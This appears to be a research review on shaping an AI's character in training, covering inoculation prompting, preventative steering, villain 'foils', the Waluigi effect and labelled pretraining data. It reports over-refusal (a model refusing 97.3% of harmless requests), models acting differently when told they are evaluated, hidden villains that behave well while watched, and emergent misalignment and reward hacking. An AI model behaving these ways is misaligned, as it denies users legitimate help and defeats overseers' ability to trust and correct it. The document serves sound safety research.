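Preventative steering makes the bad answer more expected without using words. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the method and compares it to a vaccine. The researchers start with a direction like the ones Moskvoretskii and colleagues found, a vector *v* that makes the model act maliciously when added to its internal activity. During fine-tuning on bad data, they add it on purpose. If *h* is the model's activity at some layer, the later layers receive

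*h*′ = *h* + *εv*

where *ε* sets the dose. The added vector already supplies the malice the training answers call for, so the weights have less reason to change in that direction. After training, the researchers remove the vector.

The more obvious approach is to train normally and subtract the vector whenever the model is in use. Anthropic found that this reduced the bad traits but made the model less capable. In two small open models, preventative steering caused little or no loss on a standard knowledge test. The adapters in *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* work similarly, using extra weights that developers freeze during the main training and discard afterwards.

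Grant and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompts in training on the same cruel advice. They chose strengths that interfered about equally with the learning of a harmless habit in the data, writing in capitals. A judge model scored answers for evil from 0 to 100. Ordinary training scored 91.7, preventative steering 33.3, and inoculation prompts 31.6. Stronger versions of either method prevented nearly all of the evil, but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

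The two methods differed much more when the model was already evil before the protected training began. Compared with further unprotected training, steering lowered the score by 61 points and inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one. Grant and colleagues found a possible reason when they measured the direction of the training signal as a cosine, which is positive when training pushes the model's activity towards evil and negative when it pushes away. The value was 0.012 with no protection, 0.002 with inoculation prompts, and −0.021 with steering. So the prompts removed most of the push towards evil, while steering reversed it. At that steering strength, the vector adds more evil than the training answers contain, and training corrects for the excess.

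This bears on the more ambitious hope for foils, that a model will learn what its assistant is not like. A fully credited label left the belief in a flatterer unchanged, much as the prompt's push was near zero. To move the assistant *away* from a trait, a developer may need to describe the trait as stronger than the examples show, for instance by presenting Merrick as a worse flatterer than his replies suggest. That is speculative, and the signal along this one direction is only part of the mechanism. The prompts protected the model just as well when Grant and colleagues deleted that part of the signal.

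### The conditionalisation objection

As discussed in the last section, a model may tie bad behaviour to the prompt it saw in training, which researchers call conditionalisation. An inoculated model might then behave well in a test only because the test leaves that prompt out. If conditionalisation fully explained the good results, the meaning of the prompt wouldn't matter, and training with an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about honey, would protect a model as well as training with a request for malice.

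*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* tested this by repeating seven experimental set-ups from the two papers. The researchers trained some models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus or a statement that the model was Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York. They trained others with thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so that the models had no fixed phrase to associate with the behaviour.

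Irrelevant prompts suppressed some of the trained behaviour in five of the seven set-ups. After training on bad medical advice, for example, a prompt casting the model as a chess player partly suppressed the wider misalignment but not the bad advice itself. An innocent character used as a foil could therefore appear to confine bad behaviour merely because the prompt naming it differs from the one used in testing. Even switching from one bland system prompt to another between training and testing often made a model look less misaligned. In the Spanish-and-capitals set-up, however, irrelevant prompts made the habits spread more widely.

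Fixed inoculation prompts also suppressed traits they didn't mention. In one set-up, the training answers were both French and playful, and a prompt requesting only playfulness also reduced the French. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness, as genuine inoculation should. But rewording also removed most of the protection against misalignment from the reward hacks, and all of the protection against misalignment from the insecure code.

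The replication also casts doubt on using villains. On the insecure code, the prompt describing general malice did not work, contrary to Tan's result, while a prompt asking for insecure code did. The researchers are cautious about that success too, because if a prompt already leads the model to write almost exactly what the training answers contain, the model has hardly anything left to learn, good or bad. The prompt is then closer to cancelling the training than to filtering it. They used fairly weak models and one training run per result, so some of these differences may not be reliable.

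The best reply is evidence from Grant and colleagues that the prompt's meaning matters. In their main tests, models trained with random sentences kept 97% of the evil that unprotected training produced, and models trained with neutral instructions kept 95%. Prompts about flattery had an effect between those of irrelevant and relevant prompts, leaving 66% on average, though individual prompts varied widely. Tan's placebo also failed, and Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse than requests to cheat.

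But Grant and colleagues also found some conditionalisation. When they changed the system prompt between training and testing, most of the evil that remained after inoculation disappeared, and it also fell for several of the irrelevant defences. Using several inoculation prompts instead of one also weakened the protection. In a test with flattering answers, the trait scored 94.1 without protection, 41.1 when the training used three different inoculation prompts, and 5.6 on average when it used one. A model can most easily attach a behaviour to a single fixed sentence, so some of that near-perfect protection may be conditional.

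Those who raised the objection still think that inoculation prompting, when it works well, works mainly through genuine inoculation, with an additional effect of unknown size that depends on the set-up. This view seems right, and it implies that most published figures for a single fixed prompt probably overstate the benefit. It also fits the finding in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that inoculated models misbehave again under some system prompts, including harmless ones.

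### Inoculating all training data

The broadest version of the idea is to inoculate everything a model learns from, so that nobody would need to sort good examples from bad ones. Each pre-training document and reinforcement learning task would begin with a preface, perhaps telling the model that it is a helpful AI continuing a document of unknown quality.

The evidence on whether this would work is mixed. Wichers and colleagues prepended their cheating instructions to training data that was half cheats and half honest solutions, and the model cheated less and solved more problems than the original. When they used the instructions with entirely honest data, they found no significant loss of performance at the tasks. But the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general, presumably because it had learned to ignore an instruction during training.

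Tan and colleagues got a different result with a dataset of 6,000 insecure programs, each with an unusual string in the request, and 6,000 secure programs without it. Calling the assistant malicious throughout gave little protection. The prompt worked if it described the assistant as malicious only when an unusual token appeared, and it didn't have to identify the token. In the discussion under the announcement, a member of Tan's team concludes that an inoculation prompt has to be consistent with the whole dataset.

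A reader there suggests a sentence that would apply to any reinforcement learning task, telling the model to obtain reward by any means, including unintended ones. One of the researchers replies that general instructions like this worked less well than specific ones, probably because current models can't predict the tempting shortcuts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* instead proposes varying the prompt to suit each example's content.

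### What a foil would add

Tan and colleagues replaced the instruction with a named character in one small experiment. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the model began speaking German as every character, including Bob. When the prompt was "You are Alice", Alice served as the foil by absorbing the new training, and Bob continued to speak Spanish. Bob also continued to speak Spanish when the prompt was an explicit instruction to speak German.

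Alice's name gave protection only because the model had already learned who she was. When the researchers skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" gave no protection and Bob spoke German. That is a demanding test, since the two prompts differ by a single word, but it suggests that the model would have to learn who Merrick is before a developer could start attributing bad answers to him. Even then, a name may be less reliable than an instruction. In a related experiment, where Alice wrote in capitals and Bob spoke Spanish, Bob's name worked about as well as the explicit request, but Alice's was noticeably weaker. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used reinforcement learning to compare ordinary inoculation prompts with an invented token whose meaning the model had learned beforehand. The ordinary prompts protected better in a run that trained two tasks together.

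Foils are also less simple than inoculation, which needs one sentence and no new data. Inoculation can also be combined with other methods. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied it to one ordinary model and to two models whose pre-training data had been chosen to encourage good behaviour, and found no measurable interference between inoculation and that pre-training.

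A foil might work better than inoculation when the model learns something unwanted from the request itself. An inoculated assistant practises doing bad things when asked. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, this increased willingness to follow instructions to misbehave, and one of the two also became more willing to comply with harmful requests in general. If Merrick does the misbehaving, the training data can still show the assistant refusing. However, the model also practises becoming Merrick on request, so it may still learn to misbehave when asked to play him.

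Contrasting examples could help keep unwanted behaviour out of the assistant. A researcher from Tan's team has proposed a very similar method called "anti-constitutional training", in which the model sees malicious behaviour under malicious system prompts and good behaviour under benign ones. Ordinary post-training includes only good behaviour under benign prompts. The researcher expects the trained model to behave maliciously only when the prompt is malicious. Another participant suggests using 10,000 examples in which the model exploits whatever it can and 100 honest ones, few enough for people to check every step of their reasoning.

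That plan has almost everything a foil needs except a developed character. Adding one would be worthwhile if it explained more of the bad behaviour than an instruction can. The instruction to praise users explained the compliments but not the false agreement, which was left for the model to learn. A well-drawn Merrick, who wants the client's fee and doesn't care what happens to the café, would explain both.

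## The case for leaving villains out of training

Some researchers would rather not train a model to play Merrick at all, however convincing his motives. One argument is that a model trained to play a good character already has nearly everything it needs to play the opposite, and training it on a villain makes that problem worse. Another is that developers should put their effort into good characters for the assistant to resemble.

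### The Waluigi effect

The first argument comes from Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), which claims that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. In the post's example, a prompt has a chatbot called Bob declare that he hates croissants. A reader who met Bob early in a novel might believe him, or might suspect that he lives under a tyranny that bans croissants and eats them in secret. A language model keeps both possibilities open. The secret croissant eater is the "waluigi", named after the spiteful counterpart of the amiable Luigi in Nintendo's video games.

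Nardo explains this in three ways. First, rules usually appear near violations of them, so a forum that bans talk of pink elephants probably has users who have talked about them. Second, stories tend to give a hero an opponent with the reverse traits. Third, if a character is a list of traits with a number for each, such as +0.8 for polite and −0.7 for racist, nearly all the information goes into defining politeness and racism, and reversing a sign takes very little more. Once developers have found the polite character, they therefore need little extra work to find the rude one.

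Nardo's more alarming conjecture is that a long enough conversation would end with the waluigi. The model starts with some probability on the honest Bob and some on the secret one. Because the secret Bob is pretending, he says almost everything the honest Bob would say, so another complaint about croissants hardly changes those probabilities. But the honest Bob would never praise croissants, so a single line of praise all but rules him out. The model can therefore slip from the honest Bob to the secret one, but is unlikely to slip back. As evidence, the post cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, which turned hostile in some published conversations and did not become friendly again.

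Nardo also argues that training on human ratings can't remove a waluigi who behaves well while people are watching, because his answers earn the same ratings as honest ones.

### Can a good character recover?

Readers of the post soon objected to the claim that the slip must come eventually. Suppose a luigi always writes the letter A, a waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the model starts by giving each character a 50% probability. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. After ten in a row, the probability of a waluigi is 1 in 1,025. However long the conversation lasts, the chance of ever seeing a B never exceeds 50%, which is the chance that the character was a waluigi from the start.

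Another reader partly defended the claim by pointing out that a model can only consider a limited amount of text. If that limit were ten letters, the probability of a waluigi could never fall below 1 in 1,025, so a B would turn up sooner or later. Nardo agreed that limited memory favours waluigis, but conceded that the slip isn't inevitable. Current models can read such long conversations that the limit matters only for a villain who hardly ever slips.

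The better a hidden villain pretends to be good, the more good answers it takes to offset one bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good assistant gives a bad answer once in 10,000 replies and the villain gives one in 100. One bad answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is the villain by 100, while each good answer multiplies them by about 0.99, so it takes roughly 460 good answers to offset the bad one. If the villain misbehaves 80% of the time instead, one bad answer multiplies the odds by 8,000, but each good answer multiplies them by 0.2, so six good answers are enough.

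Real models may not simulate perfect pretenders, since the base model in Amram's experiment detected hidden malice in answers that looked harmless. If subtle habits of wording reveal a villain, good behaviour is better evidence of a good character than Nardo assumed.

The claim that a good character cannot act badly is also too strong. Undercover police officers in novels are good characters who act badly, and chatbots routinely write a murderer's lines for a user's play and then go back to helping with the stage directions. The Sydney conversations are not conclusive evidence, since people tend to publish the ones that go wrong. An insult also stays in the text the model is continuing, so the model might remain rude even if it had not been simulating a hidden villain.

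Training on ratings also does not necessarily make hidden villains more of a threat, although Nardo suspected that it would. If 900 of 1,000 possible assistants are honest, 90 are openly bad and ten are hidden villains, training that removes every openly bad one raises the share of hidden villains only from 1% to 1.1%, and there are still 90 honest assistants for each of them. One commenter on the post argued that a hidden villain gains on the honest character only if training rewards the two differently. Nardo is still right that good behaviour alone cannot distinguish an honest assistant from a perfect pretender, but this applies just as much to training data without any villains.

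The argument about information has a further limit. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) suggests that training a model towards a simple trait won't make the opposite trait easier to bring out if the original data already contained both. This seems right for malice and flattery, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that a model represents such traits long before anyone trains it to be good. Nardo's worry is more plausible for an unusual rule that a developer has invented, because the model may first learn of the forbidden behaviour from being told to avoid it.

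### A villain in the open

Training on a labelled foil could make the Waluigi effect worse. If it takes little information to specify a villain by reversing a character's traits, it takes even less to specify one by name. A model trained to play Merrick will also presumably play him more fluently than a villain it has to improvise. A later section covers how easily users can call up trained behaviour of this kind.

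In other respects an open villain is safer than a hidden one. Merrick flatters every client under his own name and doesn't pretend to be frank, so a frank reply is strong evidence that Merrick isn't speaking. By the arithmetic above, a model that slips into playing him should recover fairly quickly. Merrick also fills the role of antagonist. In *101 Dalmatians*, one of Nardo's examples, the dog-loving Roger and Anita face Cruella De Vil, who wants fur, and the audience has less reason to suspect Anita once Cruella has arrived.

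But Merrick offers little protection against a hidden villain, who would keep behaving well and leave the open flattery to him. One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's questions raises the idea of training a *deceptive* foil, but that could make this problem worse, because it would give the model practice at the pretending that makes slips hard to reverse. If developers use foils at all, this is a reason to make them openly bad.

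### Good AIs to resemble

The argument for good role models starts with a model learning, early in post-training, that the assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues expect the model to draw on depictions of AIs in its training text, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. They gave Claude Opus 4 an unfinished piece of private reasoning about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued it with "making paperclips", a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Claude's post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea probably came from stories and essays about AI.

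Marks and his co-authors therefore want developers to write stories and other descriptions of AIs behaving admirably and add them to the training data, as Anthropic has already done in a stage between pre-training and post-training. This matters most for traits that good human characters rarely need, such as being comfortable with being switched off, cooperating with many copies of oneself, or having no lasting memory. They see Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character, which post-training then brings out.

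Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such material by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about other hostile non-human minds. They trained further models on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and chose either well or badly. These documents included news articles, research papers and film summaries.

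The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table gives the share of harmful choices on 2,671 questions about the situations the synthetic documents covered. All the models went through the same post-training, and the final column shows their results with a system prompt describing the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

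| Training text about AI | Harmful choices before post-training | Harmful choices after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 28% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Most AI discussion removed, good AIs added throughout | 4% | 7% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only in the last 1% of training | 74% | 43% |

Adding examples of good AIs worked far better than removing bad ones. It also reduced harmful choices before post-training from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. Once the good examples were present, removing the other AI discussion made little difference. When the prompt didn't describe the assistant, the filtered version did slightly worse after post-training, at 16% against 13%. These results support adding good examples much more than they support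 leaving villains out.

Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it chooses the alternative. This contrast within a single character may teach a model more than a story in which misbehaviour never comes up. The filtered model was trained on very little text about AIs in such situations, so it may simply not have learned the relevant considerations.

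Documents about bad AIs made the unfinished model worse, as expected, but after post-training, the model that had read them throughout training was better than the one that had read ordinary text. On the questions without matching documents, their rates were 15% and 31% respectively. The same kind of documents did lasting harm when the model read them only near the end of training, even though it saw about a tenth as many. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AIs produce a more malign assistant, but after post-training this holds only when the model reads the documents late.

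One possible explanation is that text seen early in training mainly teaches a model what bad AIs are like, while text seen late has more influence on which kind of AI it predicts the assistant will be. Tice and colleagues don't claim to understand the result. They trained each model once, and the model given text about bad AIs throughout began to improve before post-training started, while it was still being trained on that text.

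There are other reasons for caution about role models. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the good documents closely resembled the test questions. The researchers also rewrote public-domain fiction to include admirable AIs, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories matched the questions less closely and helped much less than the targeted documents, perhaps because so much of each story was about other things. Anthropic's stories may be better suited to the purpose.

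The good AIs lowered the finished models' scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points on average. Their influence survived further training on harmless programming and multiple-choice questions. However, it did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, the problem that foils are meant to solve, when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples.

### Rejecting traits without acting them out

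In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to give Llama 3 8B a good character using only 66 short statements like those in personality tests. They trained it to agree with 45 statements expressing conscientiousness, cooperation and emotional stability, and to disagree with 21 expressing flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up. None of the statements mentioned a specific harm, such as building a bomb.

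The training made agreement with the wrong statements artificially tempting. For each statement *x* with correct answer *y*, a search looks for a small change *δ* to the model's internal activity *f*(*x*) that makes the correct answer as unlikely as possible. Training then adjusts the model's weights *θ* so that it gives the correct answer anyway:

min over *θ* of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of L(*f*(*x*) + *δ*, *y*) ]

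Here *ε* limits the size of the change, and L measures how poorly the model predicts the correct answer. Preventative steering also pushes a model towards a bad trait during training, but it trains on bad answers instead of the good ones used here.

After this training, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 17% to 5%. The success rate of TAP, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request until the model complies, fell from 26% to 6%. This is some evidence against Nardo's main claim, since training in good traits made bad behaviour harder to bring out. However, none of the attacks was designed to find the exact opposite of the trained character. When Le and colleagues reversed all the target answers, TAP succeeded 38% of the time. The method had a much smaller effect on the older Llama 2, where the success rate of one automated attack fell only from 40% to 34%.

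But the trained Llama 3 also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests written to look dangerous, so much of its resistance may have come from refusing anything that sounded alarming. A follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), largely avoided this problem. Its version of Qwen3-8B resisted nearly all the attacks and refused 66% of the harmless requests, compared with 53% before training.

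The follow-up trained the model only to reject statements of bad traits. For example, it learned to answer "I insult people" with "I do not agree with this statement". The researchers compared this with several other training sets, stopping each run once 5% or fewer of the plain harmful requests succeeded. The model trained only to reject bad traits scored at least 19% higher on a short test of general knowledge than any of the others, including one trained only to agree with good traits. Merzouk and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that rejecting a bad trait requires a narrower change to the model than adopting a good one, but they haven't tested that explanation.

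The comparison also weakens the conclusion drawn from the reversed answers. In the follow-up, models trained on reversed, shuffled or irrelevant answers could also become hard to attack, but only after losing much of their general ability. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore poor evidence that a model has acquired a good character.

Even so, the method offers a way to describe vice to a model without having it play a villain. A developer worried about flattery could train the assistant to reject the statement "I praise every plan my clients bring me" without creating a character like Merrick. The assistant would then learn something about what it is not like, which is the more ambitious hope for foils. But disowning flattery is much easier than telling someone to keep their $60,000, so the assistant might still not be frank about the café.

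### Does a firm character resist corruption?

Good character training might also make the assistant's character harder to change through later fine-tuning. *Open Character Training* gave models 11 characters, each built from a written list of traits, responses to varied situations and the model's own reflections on its character. In a later informal experiment, researchers fine-tuned the Qwen 2.5 7B versions on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked them unrelated questions.

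The original model, without character training, gave severely misaligned answers 7.0% of the time. The models trained on each of the 11 characters did so less often, from 4.4% for the humorous character to 6.0% for a secretly malicious one. If the protection is real, it can't depend on the character being good. Practice at playing any consistent character may help, or any earlier fine-tuning may make later fine-tuning less effective. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison with models fine-tuned on neutral material.

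The malicious character's result means very little. With 1,200 answers from each model, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. The judge had also given this character 98 out of 100 for alignment before the bad advice, so it was apparently missing the covert malice that the training aimed for. The protection also did not extend to every character and model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the sarcastic character averaged 66 out of 100 after the bad advice, while the original model averaged 85. Sarcasm may have made it easier for that model to go from bad advice to general contempt.

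### What bad text can teach

The main argument against leaving villains out is that a model may need to learn about bad behaviour before developers can train it not to behave that way. Li and colleagues made this argument about toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). As Tice and colleagues describe the work, toxic text in pre-training helps a model learn to represent toxic output, which makes that output easier to target in later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain why the model trained on text about bad AIs from the beginning ended up better behaved.

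Toxic language is an imperfect comparison for character traits, because readers can often recognise it from the words alone. Merrick's praise would be good advice if the café were likely to succeed, so to recognise it as flattery, a model has to compare it with the quality of the plan. Still, better examples might give a model a clearer idea of a trait, as well as of toxic language. The benefit would probably be greatest for kinds of bad character that are rare in ordinary text. Pre-training data contains many murderous robots, but probably few AI advisers who are courteous, plausible and much too encouraging.

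Timing may matter even more. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, reading about bad AIs was compatible with a better assistant only when the model read about them from the start and had extensive post-training afterwards. Most proposals for foils would introduce the villain during fine-tuning, when less training is left to correct any harm. The bad AIs in that experiment weren't labelled as separate from the assistant, so a clearly labelled Merrick might do less damage at a late stage. But a developer who took the result at face value would introduce him during pre-training, as someone the model reads about, and reserve post-training for the assistant.

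## Does the model learn the label or only the behaviour?

A foil can work only if training teaches the model whose behaviour it is seeing. If the model learns Merrick's flattery but not that the flattery is his, the developer has trained the model to flatter. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with false facts, because researchers can check separately whether a model has learned a claim and whether it has learned the warning attached to it.

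### Warnings that make little difference

In *Negation Neglect*, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues (2026) made up six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python. For each claim, they generated thousands of documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was entirely false. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the large open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim's documents.

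Before this training, the model's answers agreed with the claims 2.5% of the time. Afterwards they agreed 88.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for models trained on the same documents without warnings. The researchers asked 50 questions about each claim, some designed to catch a model that was only repeating what it had read. When the model was given the same documents in a prompt, it agreed with the claims only 15.3% of the time, which shows that it could understand the warnings.

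Adding reminders around every sentence that mentioned the claim did not solve the problem. Naming the real winner, Noah Lyles, and giving similar corrections for the other claims reduced belief to 39.9%. Documents that put the negation inside the claim, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked much better. Belief was then 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other, that an invented man called Brennan Holloway was a dentist. When asked open questions, the model denied that Holloway was a dentist, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence about him.

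Labelling the documents as fiction worked no better than calling them false. In a smaller Qwen model, belief in the claim still rose from 12% to over 97%, and it rose as much when the documents gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) found that models trained on documents marked as fictional described the content as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman then trained a small additional network to edit the gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights during training, to include the information that the story was fictional. With this network and no written warning, models described the content as fictional about 91% of the time. The model could evidently learn that a story was fictional, but a written label did not teach it this reliably. Penman suggests that the method might let developers train a model on bad behaviour without the model adopting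 it, although these results concern facts, not behaviour.

### Misbehaviour marked as forbidden

Mayne and colleagues also tested behaviour, which matters more for foils. They wrote conversations in which an assistant misbehaves and began each with a warning such as "The model should not produce responses like this". They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on these as ordinary documents, without the special formatting that separates the turns of a live chat. The trained model was misaligned about as often as one trained on the same conversations without warnings. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training conversations and did not appear in every model they tried.

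This is a serious warning for anyone who plans to write "do not copy this" above a bad example. It doesn't quite test foils, though, because the label condemned the behaviour without attributing it to anyone else, and the speaker in each conversation was still an assistant.

The result also seems to conflict with inoculation prompting, but the experiments measured different things. Inoculation often does more to prevent the wider effects of bad training than the trained behaviour itself, as with Tan's insecure code. An inoculation prompt also makes the bad answer easier to predict, whereas a statement that the model should *not* answer in a certain way may make that answer harder to predict.

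### Names and sources

Models do better at learning who has a trait when the name is part of the claim. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on descriptions alone of seven invented chatbots, such as the German-speaking Pangolin. After training on 300 copies of a single description of each chatbot, the model behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, which was indistinguishable from its 2% accuracy without training. With 300 different wordings, accuracy rose to 17%, which is still low, but it improved with model size. Even small models could *recall* what a chatbot was supposed to do.

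Marks and colleagues describe a related case in which the model learned about itself. Llama Nemotron was trained on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes about the kind of data a program uses) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when told that it was being evaluated.

Varied descriptions could therefore teach a model who Merrick is before a developer attributes any flattery to him. Tan's experiment with Alice and Bob suggested that this step is necessary. However, further training can easily override this kind of knowledge. Berglund and colleagues then rewarded a model for answering in German when the prompt named Pangolin. It soon did so 88% of the time, but it also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot.

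Models can also learn which labels to trust. In another of Berglund's experiments, two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, which showed which outlet was right. The model repeated TechNews's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots when TechNews was right about 75% of those 40, and for 60% when the outlets were equally reliable.

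*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) used random strings of six characters instead of outlets. One string marked definitions that agreed with the rest of the training data, and another marked definitions that contradicted it. The string then affected how the model learned from new definitions, and the researchers suggest that the strings had come to mean something like "true" and "false". This is encouraging for foils because the label affected what the model took from new text. But Mayne and colleagues had mixed results when they tried, on a small scale, to teach a model what their warnings meant. Teaching a model the meaning of a label may take far more examples than a typical fine-tuning set contains.

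### Tags throughout pre-training

Labels have worked best when the model trains on a great deal of both good and bad text and developers then use the label to prompt the finished model. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the conditional training described earlier. They put a "good" or "bad" token (a single unit of text) before each sentence, depending on how offensive it was. When they started the finished model with the good token, its text had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pre-training. It did about as well as the ordinary model on general language tests.

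Introducing the tags early helped. In a similar experiment on leaking personal details, models trained with tags throughout pre-training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the researchers introduced the tags halfway through (lower is better). The models had only 124 million parameters, and an automated attacker could still find prompts that made them behave worse.

In this experiment, both kinds of text had a label, and the good label was always present when the model was used. In most designs with a foil, only the bad character is labelled, in the hope that the model will infer what an unlabelled assistant is like.

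In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" through harmful passages only. They then used the model's predictions of that tag to filter its output. When the trained model writes, the software takes several possible continuations and calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then chooses among the rest as usual.

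The researchers tested this after further fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, which can weaken a model's safety training. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the tags were in the pre-training data, and about 30% when they appeared only in fine-tuning. The tags may not explain the whole difference, since the second model's pre-training seems to have been ordinary in other respects too. Even without tags, adding rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals and moral lessons had reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

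*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studied the same measures and found that starting them at the beginning of pretraining was safest when the software used the tag to steer the model's output, while starting partway through was safest for ordinary text generation.

Labelling an entire training set is practical, even for a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes starting each text with a line that gives its type, language, subject area and source. These labels were meant to make training more efficient, but a developer could presumably add a character's name in the same way.

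A warning can also become part of what the assistant says. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short first-person comments to about 10% of the pre-training documents, including both harmful and harmless ones. The comments evaluated the preceding text against a written set of values, and each was placed after a marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies. Although the models still trained on the harmful text, those that trained with the comments from the start followed the written values better and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding the comments only near the end made models harder to attack but had little effect on their values.

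The model had to apply the judgement in Mayne's warnings to the text beside them. Minder's comments let the future assistant practise making the judgement, which is useful even if the model never connects it to a particular document. But the benefit shrank when post-training used ordinary answers that didn't sound like the character who wrote the comments.

### When a label helps prediction

Most of these results make sense if a model learns to use a label when the label helps it predict the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, state this idea mathematically. Let *C* be the text so far, *Y* the text that comes next and *L* the label. The most that the label can reduce the model's uncertainty is

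I(*Y*; *L* | *C*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − H(*Y* | *C*, *L*)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If the preceding text already reveals everything the label does, this quantity is zero and the model has no reason to pay attention to the label.

In Mayne's main experiment, every document about Sheeran's race carried a warning and said that he won, so the warning could not help the model predict the winner. In Korbak's training data, the same opening could lead to a polite sentence or an insult, and the token indicated which would follow. Castillo and colleagues deliberately made their labels more useful for prediction by splicing together pieces of different documents, which made the preceding text a worse guide to what came next. They also fed the labels, which described the upcoming text, through a separate channel that the text could not alter. Adversarial prompts were much less successful at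 overriding these labels than at overriding instructions to comparable models.

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) show how strongly a model can depend on a predictive label. They trained three models of seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the correct option always carried the note "(Reward: 5)". When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. The nonsense word "Florp" had as strong an effect as "Reward". In a similar experiment with science questions, a model followed the misplaced note 95% of the time if the note had always marked the correct option in training, but only 5% of the time if it had done so half the time.

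Consistent labels are therefore essential. But the result with "Florp" shows that a label can control behaviour without meaning anything, so a model could flatter only under Merrick's name without having learned anything about him or the assistant.

The prediction account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a model believes a story rather than disbelieving it when the warning is useless for prediction. Mayne and colleagues tested this with the false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained a model on documents full of warnings, along with answers to 150 questions that kept it from asserting the claim. It learned to predict the documents just as well as a model that believed in the eruption. But when they continued training without the answers, belief quickly returned. They conclude that training has a bias towards treating claims as true, but leave the origin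 of this bias open.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest support for foils. Like Mayne's team, the researchers found that disclaimers did little to stop Llama 3.3 70B from believing false claims, unless the claims were absurd, such as a new law of gravity. They then trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt set out the false story, stated that it was false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed the story. The researchers suggest that the training affected a role-playing character and left the model's usual truthful character unchanged.

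If that is right, Merrick could absorb flattery in the same way. But the prompt also contained the false story, so there was less for the model to learn from the answers. In a brief additional experiment, Mayne's team found that describing the claim in the user's message, without training on that description, was enough to stop the model believing it, so pretending may not have been necessary. However, one of Slocum's ineffective disclaimers also summarised the false story, though at the top of a document instead of in a system prompt. The format may matter as much as the pretence, since an instruction to pretend was less effective in documents than in conversations.

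| Label | What it adds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings around a false story (Mayne and colleagues) | a judgement the model doesn't need for prediction | 88.6% belief, against 92.4% without warnings |
| "Did not" inside the claim (Mayne and colleagues) | a different statement to learn | 0% and 7% belief |
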